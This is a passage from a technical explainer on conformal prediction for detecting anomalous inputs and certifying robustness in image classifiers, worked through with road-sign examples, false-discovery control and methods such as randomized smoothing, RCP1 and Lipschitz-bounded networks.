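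With n = 999 and α = 0.01, k is 10, so the system rejects a photograph when at most 9 calibration scores are at least as high as its own. Nine such scores give a p-value of 10/1000 = 0.01, and a tenth would raise it to 0.011, which is too high to reject. If no scores are tied, the false alarm rate is exactly 1%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so with fewer than 99 calibration photographs the system could not reject anything at this level.

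A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of ordinary photographs look at least this strange, not that this photograph has a 1% chance of being ordinary. "Ordinary" means drawn in the same way as the calibration photographs, so if those were taken in a clear summer, photographs from a foggy winter can push the false alarm rate above 1%. Reweighting the calibration scores can correct for some such shifts. The proof doesn't depend on the inputs being images, so fraud checks and phishing filters can use the same test.

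### From the average calibration set to the one in use

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected, but the company has only one. For each calibration photograph, some share of all ordinary photographs would score at least as high. If the scores have no ties, these 999 shares behave like random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The system rejects everything that scores above the tenth-highest calibration score, so its actual false alarm rate is the tenth-smallest share. This rate has a Beta(10, 990) distribution, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Roughly 7% of calibration sets give a false alarm rate above 1.5%.

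The standard deviation of the false alarm rate is about 1/√(nα) of its mean, so a lower α needs more calibration data. Reducing it to a tenth of the mean takes about 10,000 photographs at α = 0.01, but only about 1,000 at α = 0.1. Novello and colleagues tested the theory at α = 0.1 with 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each, drawn from a large collection of house-number images. They measured the false alarm rate for each set on the more than 520,000 remaining images, and the 53 rates closely followed the predicted Beta distribution.

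A company that uses a single threshold can guard against an unlucky calibration set by raising the threshold. If it rejects a photograph only when at most 5 of the 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the photograph's, the average false alarm rate drops to 0.6%, and the actual rate is below 1% for at least 90% of calibration sets.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give a correction that covers every threshold at once. They choose limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is at most bᵢ for every i. They replace a p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. For at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets, the corrected p-values keep the false alarm rate below α for any α the user picks, even one picked after seeing the scores. Statisticians call this calibration-conditional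 validity.

The correction makes rejections rarer. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. A cruder bound that adds the same amount to every p-value would raise the smallest to about 0.04, so no input could be rejected at the 1% level.

Novello and colleagues apply the same idea to the performance measures researchers report. An AUROC computed from a finite test set can be too high by chance, which is a problem if a regulator relies on it to certify a safety-critical system. Their "conformal AUROC" uses the corrected false alarm rates, so with high probability it does not overstate the detector's performance.

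### Empty prediction sets as rejections

The test so far ignores the labels. A version that uses them calculates one p-value for each class y, comparing the new photograph only with calibration photographs of that class. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) gives the formula

p_y(x) = (1 + number of class-y calibration scores at least as high as s(x, y)) / (n_y + 1),

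where n_y is the number of calibration photographs of class y. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value is above α. If none is above α, the set is empty and the system rejects the photograph.

The same proof shows that the set for an ordinary stop sign lacks the label "stop" with probability at most α. An empty set contains no labels, so the false alarm rate for stop signs is at most α, and the same holds for every other class. A single threshold for all signs doesn't guarantee this, since it could reject 5% of the photographs of one rare sign and still reject only 1% of photographs overall.

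The stricter guarantee needs enough calibration data for every class. At α = 0.01, a class with fewer than 99 calibration photographs always has a p-value above 0.01, so its label appears in every prediction set. If even one sign is this rare, no set is ever empty and no input is rejected.

The choice of score matters even more. The earlier example of split conformal prediction scored each label by one minus its softmax probability, so the set was empty when the probability was spread over all forty signs. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) points out that the set should instead contain all the signs, because such an image could be any of them. An outlier can still get a high probability for one label, since the softmax only compares the labels with each other. The paper recommends scoring how typical the image is of each class, p(x|y), instead of how probable each class is given the image,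 p(y|x).

For example, suppose the network reduces each image to one number, which has mean 0 for "50" signs and mean 4 for "80" signs, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. An image at 12 is practically certain to be an "80" if those are the only two options. But it lies eight standard deviations from the average "80" and twelve from the average "50", so a distance score gives both labels a tiny p-value and the set is empty. An image at 2 is equally likely to be either sign. It lies two standard deviations from each average, and about 5% of ordinary signs lie at least that far from their own average, so at α = 0.01 the set contains both labels.

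*Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) introduces BCOPS, a method that abstains on an input by giving it an empty prediction set. BCOPS combines ordinary classification algorithms with the conformal test, and tries to find scores that keep the right label in the set and wrong labels out for the inputs the system will meet. The coverage guarantee doesn't limit how many outliers get a non-empty set, so *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) separately measures how often BCOPS abstains on outliers.

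The share of empty sets also indicates how reliable the other predictions are. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) gives the example of α = 0.2 with 20% of the sets empty. The empty sets already account for all the expected errors, so most of the other predictions should be right. But this reasoning assumes exchangeable test data, and it fails if the empty sets come from out-of-distribution inputs, such as a batch of lunch photographs.

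### Testing a whole batch

When bad inputs are rare, most rejections can be needless even if the false alarm rate is low. If the company checks stored photographs in batches and a person has to inspect every rejected one, it may therefore prefer to limit the share of rejections that are needless. The false discovery rate is the expected value of this share, which counts as zero if the system rejects nothing.

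The standard way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which takes m p-values and a target rate α:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Reject the k inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if there is no such k.

With ten inputs and α = 0.1, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.018, 0.035 and 0.038 and the rest are above 0.2, the procedure rejects four inputs. It uses the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is within its limit. Here k is 4, because 0.038 is below 0.04, so the third input is rejected even though its p-value is above the limit of 0.03.

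The limits make sense because a threshold of αk/m rejects at most m × αk/m = αk ordinary inputs on average, which is a share α of k rejections. This argument is incomplete because k depends on the p-values, but if the p-values are independent, the false discovery rate is provably at most α times the share of ordinary inputs in the batch.

Conformal p-values are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If its scores happen to be low, every new photograph looks stranger than it should. This invalidates some tests, including Fisher's combination test, which multiplies the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues proved that with a large calibration set and three times as many test inputs, a Fisher test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on 20.5% of clean batches. As the ratio of test inputs to calibration inputs grows, this rate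 approaches 50%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure's guarantee still holds. An older theorem shows that it holds whenever a larger p-value for one ordinary input can only make the other p-values tend to be larger, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that conformal p-values have this property.

Suppose we add the score of one ordinary test photograph, with p-value p₁, to the n calibration scores. For every other test photograph i, let Cᵢ be the number of these n + 1 scores that are at least as high as photograph i's score. The counts don't depend on which of the n + 1 scores came from the first photograph. By exchangeability, that photograph is equally likely to have any rank among them, whatever the counts are, so p₁ is independent of the counts. Since pᵢ uses only the original n scores, it equals (1 + Cᵢ)/(n + 1), minus 1/(n + 1) if the first photograph scored at least as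 high as photograph i. If p₁ increases while the counts stay fixed, the first photograph's score falls. It may drop below photograph i's score, which removes the subtraction, so pᵢ either increases or stays the same.

The proof assumes that the bad inputs are independent of the calibration data, which an attacker who has seen those data could violate. The guarantee also limits only the share of rejections that are needless, not their number. If someone floods a batch of 1,000 with 900 obviously strange images, the procedure at α = 0.1 rejects them all and its threshold rises to about 0.09, so it also rejects about 9% of the ordinary photographs. A company worried about flooding would do better with a fixed threshold.

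The false discovery rate, like the 1% false alarm rate, is an average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues tested their correction on several standard data sets, using a target rate of 0.2 and a variant of the procedure that also estimates how many inputs are ordinary. The table shows the false discovery rate for an unlucky calibration set (the 90th percentile) and the average power (the share of outliers the procedure finds).

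| Data | Unlucky rate, uncorrected | Unlucky rate, corrected | Power, uncorrected | Power, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle sensors | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| Card fraud | 0.228 | 0.202 | 0.679 | 0.611 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.266 | 0.173 | 0.417 | 0.096 |
| Mammography | 0.286 | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.059 |

The correction costs almost nothing when outliers are easy to find, but on the digits it loses more than three quarters of the detections.

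Even with a good calibration set, a particular batch can have far more needless rejections than the average. A false discovery rate of 10% could mean that nine batches out of ten have no needless rejections and every rejection in the tenth is needless. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) bounds the actual share of rejections that are needless in a given batch, for all thresholds at once.

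The joint distribution of ordinary p-values depends only on the numbers of calibration and test inputs, whatever the data and the score, so a computer can simulate it with random numbers. Song and colleagues use the simulations to find a curve G(t) such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of m ordinary p-values below t is at most G(t) for every t. The number of needless rejections at threshold t is then at most m × G(t). If this limit is 20 and the system rejects 80 photographs, at most a quarter of the rejections are needless. The guarantee still holds if the company tries several thresholds on the same batch and keeps the one it likes best, whereas the usual Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee would not.

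Two refinements tighten the bound. Loosening the threshold can't add more needless rejections than total rejections, so a good bound at a strict threshold also limits the number of needless rejections at a looser one. The p-values also give an upper limit on how many inputs in the batch are ordinary, and using this limit in place of m lowers the bound.

### How many bad inputs the test can find

All of these procedures can keep their guarantees while rejecting nothing. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) works out when this happens to the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. With 1,000 calibration photographs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1001. With 1,000 test photographs and α = 0.1, the procedure can reject k photographs only if their p-values are at most k/10,000, which is below 1/1001 unless k is at least 10. So the procedure rejects either nothing or at least ten photographs.

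If the batch contains only five bad photographs, at least five ordinary ones must also have very small p-values before the procedure can reject anything. This is rare, so the procedure's power is only 0.031 even if all five bad photographs score higher than every ordinary one, and a better detector cannot raise it. With ten perfectly separated bad photographs, the power is 1.

Collecting more calibration data makes it possible to find all five. When m₁ bad inputs all have the smallest possible p-value, their p-values alone are enough to get them rejected if n + 1 is at least m/(αm₁), which here is 2,000. Below this point, extra data can slightly reduce power. Hennhöfer and Preisach calculate that power falls from 0.363 with 1,750 calibration photographs to 0.333 with 1,998, then jumps to 1 with 1,999.

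These limits come from the guarantee on false discoveries. With the original 1,000 calibration photographs, a fixed 1% threshold on each photograph would catch all five anomalies, but it would also flag about ten ordinary photographs. The fixed threshold is also simpler for a car that must decide on each sign as it appears, because the Benjamini-Hochberg decision on one photograph depends on the rest of the batch. Hennhöfer and Preisach found that, with 2,500 calibration inputs and a detector with an AUROC of 0.99, the chance of catching a single anomaly fell from 0.745 in a batch of 25 to 0.447 in a batch of 250. Replacing nine of the ordinary inputs in the larger batch with anomalies raised the chance of catching the first anomaly to 0.699, although its p-value had not changed.

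Requiring calibration-conditional validity tightens the limits. With 1,000 calibration points and δ = 0.1, the smallest corrected p-value is 0.0046, so in the example above the procedure needs at least 46 rejections instead of 10. In one simulation with 1,000 calibration points, the uncorrected procedure had a power of 0.557, but its false discovery rate exceeded the 10% target for 31% of calibration sets. The correction lowered that share to at most 2%, but it also lowered the power to 0.001. With 5,000 calibration points, the power was 0.481 with the correction and 0.608 without it.

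AUROC is a poor guide to power, because it averages over all false alarm rates and these procedures use only the lowest ones. Hennhöfer and Preisach compared two simulated detectors, each with an AUROC of 0.9. They described each detector by the distribution of u, the share of ordinary inputs that look at least as strange as a random anomaly. This distribution is Beta(1, 9) for the first detector and Beta(1/9, 1) for the second. Both distributions have a mean of 0.1, and AUROC is one minus this mean.

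If 5% of the test inputs are anomalies and α = 0.1, there are only enough anomalies to justify rejections at a false alarm rate of about 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%. At that rate, the first detector catches 1 − 0.995⁹ = 4.4% of anomalies and the second catches 0.005^(1/9) = 55.5%. The first ranks almost every anomaly above the typical ordinary input but few near the very top, while the second ranks many at the top and some as quite ordinary. In simulations with 1,000 calibration points and 1,000 test points, the first had a power of 0.0002 and the second 0.495. More calibration data would barely help the first, whose power was only 0.001 even when the distribution of ordinary scores was known exactly. Another simulated detector, with an AUROC of 0.8, found far more anomalies than the first, with a power of 0.096.

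Power can also vary widely between calibration sets, even with the same detector and the same amount of data. With a detector of AUROC 0.99, 2% anomalies and 1,000 calibration points, average power was 0.431, but power was about 0.10 at the 10th percentile of calibration sets and 0.71 at the 90th.

### Outliers in the calibration set

The false alarm proof assumes that every calibration photograph is ordinary, but a few bad ones may slip in unnoticed. Suppose 10 of the 999 calibration photographs are bad and score higher than all the ordinary ones. Every ordinary test photograph that scores below those ten has a p-value of at least 11/1000, so at α = 0.01 the system accepts it. The system rejects a new bad photograph only if it scores higher than at least one of the ten. The false alarm rate falls almost to zero, and the miss rate goes up.

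Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved that contamination lowers the false alarm rate in this way whenever the bad calibration inputs tend to score higher than the ordinary ones. It can raise the rate if they score lower, for example because an attacker planted them. But with n₀ ordinary inputs among n calibration inputs, the rate is at most α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1), because removing the bad inputs can only reduce the number of calibration scores as high as the new input's. If 5% of the calibration photographs are bad, a 1% rate can rise to about 1.05%.

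The more serious problem is that the test loses power to detect outliers. The obvious remedy, removing the highest-scoring calibration images, breaks the guarantee. Bashari and colleagues tested this remedy with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images and six other collections as outliers. When 3% of the calibration images were outliers and the target false alarm rate was 1%, the standard test had a rate of 0.5%. Removing the highest-scoring 3% of calibration images raised the rate to 2.7%, because this also removed ordinary images with high scores.

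They suggest having a person label the 50 highest-scoring calibration images and removing only the true outliers. In the same test, this gave a false alarm rate of 1.0% and found about 1.52 times as many outliers as the standard test, compared with 1.55 times for a perfectly clean calibration set. Labelling 50 randomly chosen images and calibrating on only the ordinary ones could not flag anything at this level, because the smallest p-value would be at least 1/51.

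### Using labelled outliers

A company that already has some bad photographs can get a better score by training a classifier to separate them from ordinary signs. It then calibrates the score on held-out ordinary signs as before. The false alarm guarantee holds whether or not new bad inputs resemble the old ones, but the power depends on that resemblance. For example, a score trained on pictures of lunches may not help detect foreign signs.

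Choosing between several such scores is riskier. If the company tries them all on the calibration and test photographs and keeps the one that rejects the most, the test scores may no longer be exchangeable with the calibration scores. The same problem arises if it uses the batch to learn when or where bad inputs are common, such as during one hour or at one junction.

*Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) avoids it by pairing each test input with a fresh ordinary one. Both members of a pair get the same weight, which is larger if the time or place makes outliers more likely. The procedures that choose the score and the weights must give the same result if the members of any pair swap places. An ordinary test input is then equally likely to look more or less strange than its partner. So the number of pairs in which the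 partner looks stranger, counted up to a given threshold, estimates how many ordinary test inputs the system would reject.

Suppose that, among the pairs below the threshold, the test input is the stranger of the two in 60 pairs and its partner is the stranger in 5. The estimated share of needless rejections is then (1 + 5)/60, or 10%. The method needs as many extra ordinary inputs as there are test inputs. Because of the 1 in the numerator, it also needs at least ten rejections to reach a 10% target, so even with labelled outliers it can't reject only five bad photographs at that target.

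## Third view: prediction sets that stay valid under any small attack

A known false alarm rate doesn't help when someone alters a stop sign, because the altered photograph may pass the test. Methods in the third group aim to provide a guarantee for attacked images too, assuming that the attacker can change an image only within a known radius. Most of them use robust conformal prediction, which enlarges the sets of split conformal prediction so that they contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α whatever the attacker does within that radius.

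### How far ordinary coverage falls

The usual measure of an attack's size is the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues attacked ordinary prediction sets that had a 90% coverage target, using PGD, which takes many small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error. When the attack was limited to an ℓ2 distance of 0.03, coverage on CIFAR-10 fell to 87.8%. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size alters each value by only about a seventh of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

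Coverage falls as attacks get stronger. In a simulated game where a model predicts an interval for the players' total reward, coverage was 83.4% when the attacker could change every input value by 0.02, and 74.5% at 0.04. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that an undefended network's coverage on CIFAR-10 dropped to nearly zero even when the attacker could make only very small changes.

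Coverage falls because the attacker raises the image's score at its true label, so the image is no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and an attack can raise any score by 0.1. The true label can then drop out of the prediction set for any image where it scored between 0.75 and 0.85. If 6% of images are in that range, the attack can reduce coverage from 90% to 84%. Calibrating on attacked images would help only if future attacks resembled those used for calibration.

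### Robust coverage

Let B(x) be the set of all images within distance r of x. A prediction set C has robust coverage at radius r if

P(Y is in C(x̃) for every x̃ in B(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is the clean test image and Y its true label. The attacker may know the network, the calibration data and the true label. The calibration images themselves are assumed to be clean.

Nearly all methods start from a proved bound on how far an attack can move the score. They can apply this bound at test time or calibration time.

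At test time, the system receives x̃ but not the clean image x. For each label y, it calculates a lower bound on the score over all images within r of x̃, and keeps y if this bound is at most the ordinary threshold q. Since x is one of those images, the bound for the true label is no higher than that label's score on x. The robust set for x̃ therefore contains the true label whenever the ordinary set for x would, which happens with probability at least 1 − α.

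During calibration, the system calculates an upper bound on each image's true-label score over all attacks within r, and sets the threshold from these bounds. Let Mᵢ be the highest true-label score that any such attack on image i can produce, where image n + 1 is the test image. The values M₁, …, Mₙ₊₁ are exchangeable because each is the same function of its image and label, so Mₙ₊₁ is at most the usual quantile of M₁, …, Mₙ with probability at least 1 − α. The threshold is at least as high as that quantile, and the attacked test image's true-label score is at most Mₙ₊₁, so the true label stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α.

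Bounding at calibration time adds no work when the car is on the road. Bounding at test time is slower, but the radius can vary from image to image without a new calibration. If an attack can change any score by at most a fixed amount M, both versions give the same set, which contains every label that scores at most q + M. In the road-sign example with q = 0.85 and M = 0.1, the set keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.05 instead of 0.15.

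A robust prediction set always includes every label in the ordinary set. Robust sets are larger even for clean images, because the system cannot distinguish clean images from attacked ones. A loose bound inflates the sets until they contain every label, so much of the research is about finding tighter bounds with a reasonable amount of computation.

### Randomized smoothing

An ordinary network's output can change abruptly between two nearly identical images. Randomized smoothing replaces that output with its average over many copies of the image, each with random noise added to every pixel. Two nearby images have nearly the same noisy copies, so their averages must be close for any network.

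For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the exact bound is simple. Take any yes-or-no test of an image, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x passes it. If an attacker moves x by at most r, the probability is still at least

g(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

This follows from the worst case, a test that passes with probability p around x and as rarely as possible around x̃. To construct it, we rank points by the ratio of their likelihood as noisy copies of x to their likelihood as noisy copies of x̃, then add them to the passing region from the highest ratio down until the region has probability p around x. For Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on a point's position along the line from x to x̃, so the worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Along that line,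 a noisy copy of x lies at σZ, where Z is standard normal, and it passes if σZ ≤ t. This has probability p when t = σΦ⁻¹(p). After the attack the copy lies at σZ + r, so it passes with probability Φ((t − r)/σ), which is g(p).

With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, a probability of 0.9 can fall to Φ(1.28 − 0.5) = 0.78. If σ is doubled to 1, the probability can fall only to 0.85, but the network has to classify much noisier images. In practice, the network is therefore trained on noisy images.

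### The cost of sampling

Gendler, Weng and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, RSCP, in 2021. It needs a score between 0 and 1. It averages this score over noisy copies of the input and applies Φ⁻¹ to the average. The smoothing bound also holds for such averages, so an attack can raise the transformed score by at most r/σ. RSCP raises the threshold by the same amount.

The average is over infinitely many possible noisy copies, so RSCP estimates it from a few hundred. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, pointed out that RSCP's proof did not account for the estimation error, so the guarantee did not hold for the method as people ran it. Adding error bounds to every calibration score is impractical, because with 10,000 calibration images and 99.9% confidence in each bound, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰,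 or about 0.00005.

Their repair, RSCP+, uses the estimated average itself as the score. Every image gets its noise in the same way, so the estimates are exchangeable and the calibration images need no error bounds. Only two errors need bounds, one for the clean version of the test image and one for its attacked version. With N noisy copies, each error exceeds b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) with probability at most β. RSCP+ adds b once for each error and calibrates at 1 − α + 2β to allow for the chance that either error exceeds b.

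This makes the guarantee valid but can make the sets useless. With N = 256 and β = 0.001, b is 0.116. If the threshold is 0.85 and r/σ = 0.5, adding b gives 0.966, the allowance for the attack raises this to 0.99, and adding b again gives 1.106. No score can exceed 1, so every label goes into every set. With these settings, the same happens for any threshold above about 0.64. Without further changes, RSCP+ returned all the labels on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

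Yan and colleagues then replaced each raw score with its rank among 500 held-out scores and applied a steep S-shaped curve, which leaves few scores close to the threshold. Raising the threshold then adds fewer extra labels. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.125, the average set had 2.29 labels with 256 noisy copies and 1.82 with 4,096. Jeary and colleagues had less success with this transformation on a network that had not been trained with noise. For some random choices of held-out data, their sets still contained every label.

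CAS, which Zargarbashi, Bojchevski and a colleague published in 2024, gets tighter bounds by using the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of only their average. It still needs thousands of noisy copies of each input. With 2,000 copies and a 90% coverage target on ImageNet, its prediction sets contained all 1,000 labels when the method accounted for sampling error.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski cut the number of copies with BinCP, which records only whether each noisy copy scores below a cut-off. They chose the cut-off so that, for about 90% of calibration images, at least 60% of the noisy copies score below it at the true label. On clean images, keeping every label that reaches 60% gives ordinary coverage. An attack with r/σ = 0.5 can reduce that share from 60% to g(0.6) = 40%, so the robust set keeps every label that reaches 40%. This calculation is needed only once because g depends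 only on the probability. Counts of yes-or-no outcomes also have tighter error bounds than averages of arbitrary scores. On CIFAR-10, about 150 copies were enough to give small sets.

### One noisy copy

A car passing a sign may not have time to run a large network 150 times. RCP1, the method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025), needs only one run per image. It adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the test image, then runs split conformal prediction at a stricter level. Because it doesn't estimate an average, it has no sampling error to correct.

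Let E₁, …, Eₙ₊₁ be independent draws of Gaussian noise, and let Sᵢ = s(Xᵢ + Eᵢ, Yᵢ) be the score of noisy image i at its true label. Set the threshold q from S₁, …, Sₙ in the usual way, but at level 1 − α′ instead of 1 − α. The proof has four steps, and we choose α′ at the end.

1. Every image gets its noise in the same way, so the n + 1 noisy scores are exchangeable. For a clean test image, Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q therefore has probability at least 1 − α′.
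2. Now fix the calibration data, their noise, and the test image and its label. Only Eₙ₊₁ is still random. Let β be the probability, over this last draw alone, that Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. The probability in step 1 is the average of β, so this average is at least 1 − α′.
3. The attacker replaces Xₙ₊₁ with an image at most r away. With everything else fixed, "the score is at most q" is a yes-or-no test of a noisy image, so the smoothing bound applies. The test image still passes with probability at least g(β).
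4. The function g is increasing and convex, which means that its slope never decreases. Writing a = r/σ and t = Φ⁻¹(β), the slope is exp(at − a²/2), which grows with β. The average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so coverage under attack is at least g(1 − α′).

To guarantee 1 − α under attack, choose α′ so that g(1 − α′) = 1 − α, which gives

1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ).

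With σ = 0.5, r = 0.25 and a 90% target, the calibration level is Φ(1.28 + 0.5), or about 96.3%. With 999 calibration images, the threshold is the 963rd smallest noisy score instead of the 900th. Calibrating at 90% would guarantee only about 78% coverage under attack.

The proof needs convexity because the attacker's effect depends on how β varies between images. If β were 0.9 for every image, an attack could reduce coverage to 78%. If β were 1 for 90% of images and 0 for the rest, coverage would stay at 90%, because g(1) = 1 and g(0) = 0. The proof shows that the first case is the worst, so the company doesn't need to know how β varies.

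The system must draw the noise for the test image after the attacker has chosen the image. Step 3 uses a probability over Eₙ₊₁, which is irrelevant if the attacker knows the draw in advance, because s(x + Eₙ₊₁, y) is then a fixed function that is as easy to fool as an undefended network. The methods that use many copies need fresh noise for the same reason. An attacker who can resubmit an image gets a new draw each time. If the prediction set contains the true label with probability 0.9 on each try, the probability that it omits the label at least once in ten independent tries is 65%.

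RCP1's guarantee is also slightly weaker than robust coverage as defined above. Earlier methods aim for sets that contain the true label for every image in the ball at once, whereas RCP1's sets contain it with the promised probability for whichever image the attacker picks. RCP1's sets vary more from run to run than BinCP's because each depends on a single draw of noise.

The same argument works for other kinds of error. Zargarbashi and colleagues applied it to street scenes, where the system marked pixels that might show a pedestrian and was allowed to miss 15% of the true pedestrian pixels on average. For σ = 0.25 and r = 0.06, the corresponding formula requires calibrating to a miss rate of about 10%. Pedestrians filled 1.6% of the average image, while the ordinary system marked 18.9% and the robust one 25.2%.

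### Bounds from the network itself

Other methods use the network's weights instead of adding noise. VRCP, by Jeary and colleagues, uses neural network verifiers, which start with the set of images an attacker could produce and calculate limits on each layer's output in turn. The final limits on each label's probability give the score bounds directly. VRCP can run the verifier at test time or during calibration. It also works for other measures of distance, such as a limit on the change to each pixel, and for models that predict numbers.

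At r = 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the test-time version had 98.6% coverage under attack with 4.45 labels per set, while the calibration-time version had 99.5% with 5.02. Ordinary sets had 1.72 labels. The amount by which coverage exceeds 90% shows how loose the limits are, and they usually get looser as a network gets deeper. Verification took about half a second per image for the CIFAR-10 network and seven seconds for a larger CIFAR-100 network. Both networks were small, and the CIFAR-10 network classified only 76.5% of test images correctly.

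Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, made the bound easy to compute by training networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r moves its output by at most Lr. For a standard network, one can multiply the constants of the layers, but the result is usually far too large. Ten layers that can each double a change give a bound of 1,024, even if no change to a real image is amplified nearly that much.

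The lip-rcp method turns the raw output z for label y into the score 1 − sigmoid((z − b)/T). The sigmoid is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, and b and T are fixed numbers. The score has a slope of at most 1/(4T), so an attack can change it by at most r/(4T). With T = 0.25 and r = 0.03, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.88 is enough to keep the prediction sets valid. The method needs no sampling or verifier and takes hardly longer than ordinary conformal prediction.

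On one 1-Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10, with r = 0.03, lip-rcp gave sets of 1.89 labels in 10 seconds per run. CAS gave 2.30 labels in 2,615 seconds, and the verifier ran out of memory. The drawback is that the company can't use whichever network is most accurate. One of the 1-Lipschitz networks was 72.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, while a standard vision transformer that Zargarbashi and colleagues used was 97.9% accurate. The built-in limit also applies only to ℓ2 distance.

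### How large the sets are

The table lists set sizes for a 90% coverage target. The BinCP sizes are calculated from the reported differences between BinCP and RCP1. The RSCP+ sizes use the transformed scores and, on ImageNet, a tighter error bound.

| Method | Images | Radius | Network runs per image | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ | CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 256 | 2.3 |
| RSCP+ | ImageNet | 0.25 | 256 | 59 |
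| CAS | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1,024 | 2.3 |
| CAS | ImageNet | 0.02 | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| BinCP | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 150 | 3.8 |
| BinCP | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 150 | 5.9 |
| RCP1 | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1 | 3.7 |
| RCP1 | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 1 | 10 |
| RCP1 | ImageNet | 0.25 | 1 | 34 |
| RCP1 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 1 | 98 |
| VRCP (test time) | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1, plus the verifier | 4.5 |
| lip-rcp | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1 | 1.9 |
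| lip-rcp | ImageNet | 0.02 | 1 | 111 |

The networks differ, so these results don't rank the methods. The fairest comparison on ImageNet is between RSCP+ and RCP1 at r = 0.25, where both used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. RCP1 produced sets little more than half the size of RSCP+'s and ran the network once instead of 256 times.

RCP1's speed also allows bigger networks. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested an ImageNet pipeline in which a diffusion model with 552 million parameters removes the noise before a large transformer classifies the image. The pipeline took under three minutes for 5,000 images with RCP1, but would take almost six hours with 128 noisy copies of each image, the number BinCP needs for comparable sets.

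RCP1 does worse than BinCP at large radii. For r = 0.75 and σ = 0.5, RCP1 has to calibrate at 99.7%, which is impossible with fewer than about 370 calibration images, regardless of the network's quality. The CIFAR-10 tests used about 200, so every set contained all ten labels. BinCP keeps the conformal level near 90% and instead lowers the required share of passing copies, so it could still return smaller sets.

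All these radii are small. Turning a single pixel from black to white moves an image by √3, or about 1.73, which is more than twice the largest radius in the table. A sticker on a stop sign or thick fog changes an image far more than the guarantee covers.

### Auditing ordinary sets

A company that finds these sets too large could keep the ordinary ones and measure how far an attack could lower their coverage. For each image in a test sample, it computes an upper bound on the true label's score over all attacks within r. If the bound is at most q, no such attack can remove the label from the set. The share of images that pass this check estimates the lowest coverage an attacker could cause.

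Gendler and colleagues had proposed a guarantee of this kind, but Massena and colleagues found an error in its proof. The CAS paper had repeated the error. The guarantee used the calibration images twice, to set the threshold and to estimate coverage under attack. The estimate therefore depends on which calibration images happen to be drawn, but the proof used a lemma that holds only for numbers fixed in advance. The problem arises even without an attack. With 99 calibration images and a 90% target, exactly 90 of their scores are at or below the threshold if there are no ties, even if the threshold happens to be too low and covers only 86% of new images.

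Massena and colleagues use a separate sample of m images instead. Their result holds for the particular calibration set in use, for any attack and for every radius at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the new sample. It applies an exact binomial error bound at up to m − 1 radii and fills the gaps between them using the fact that worst-case coverage can only fall as the radius grows. (The proof also needs an allowance of 1/m, which the main theorem leaves out. With 5,000 images this is only 0.02 percentage points.)

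Suppose 4,300 of 5,000 images, or 86%, are certain to keep their true label at r = 0.03. With δ = 0.0001, the audit guarantees that coverage under attack is at least about 83%. The company can then decide whether that is acceptable or it needs larger sets. The quality of the audit depends on the quality of its score bounds. In tests on CIFAR-10, the 1-Lipschitz networks gave less pessimistic results than a verifier did on the small networks it could handle.

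### Poisoned calibration data

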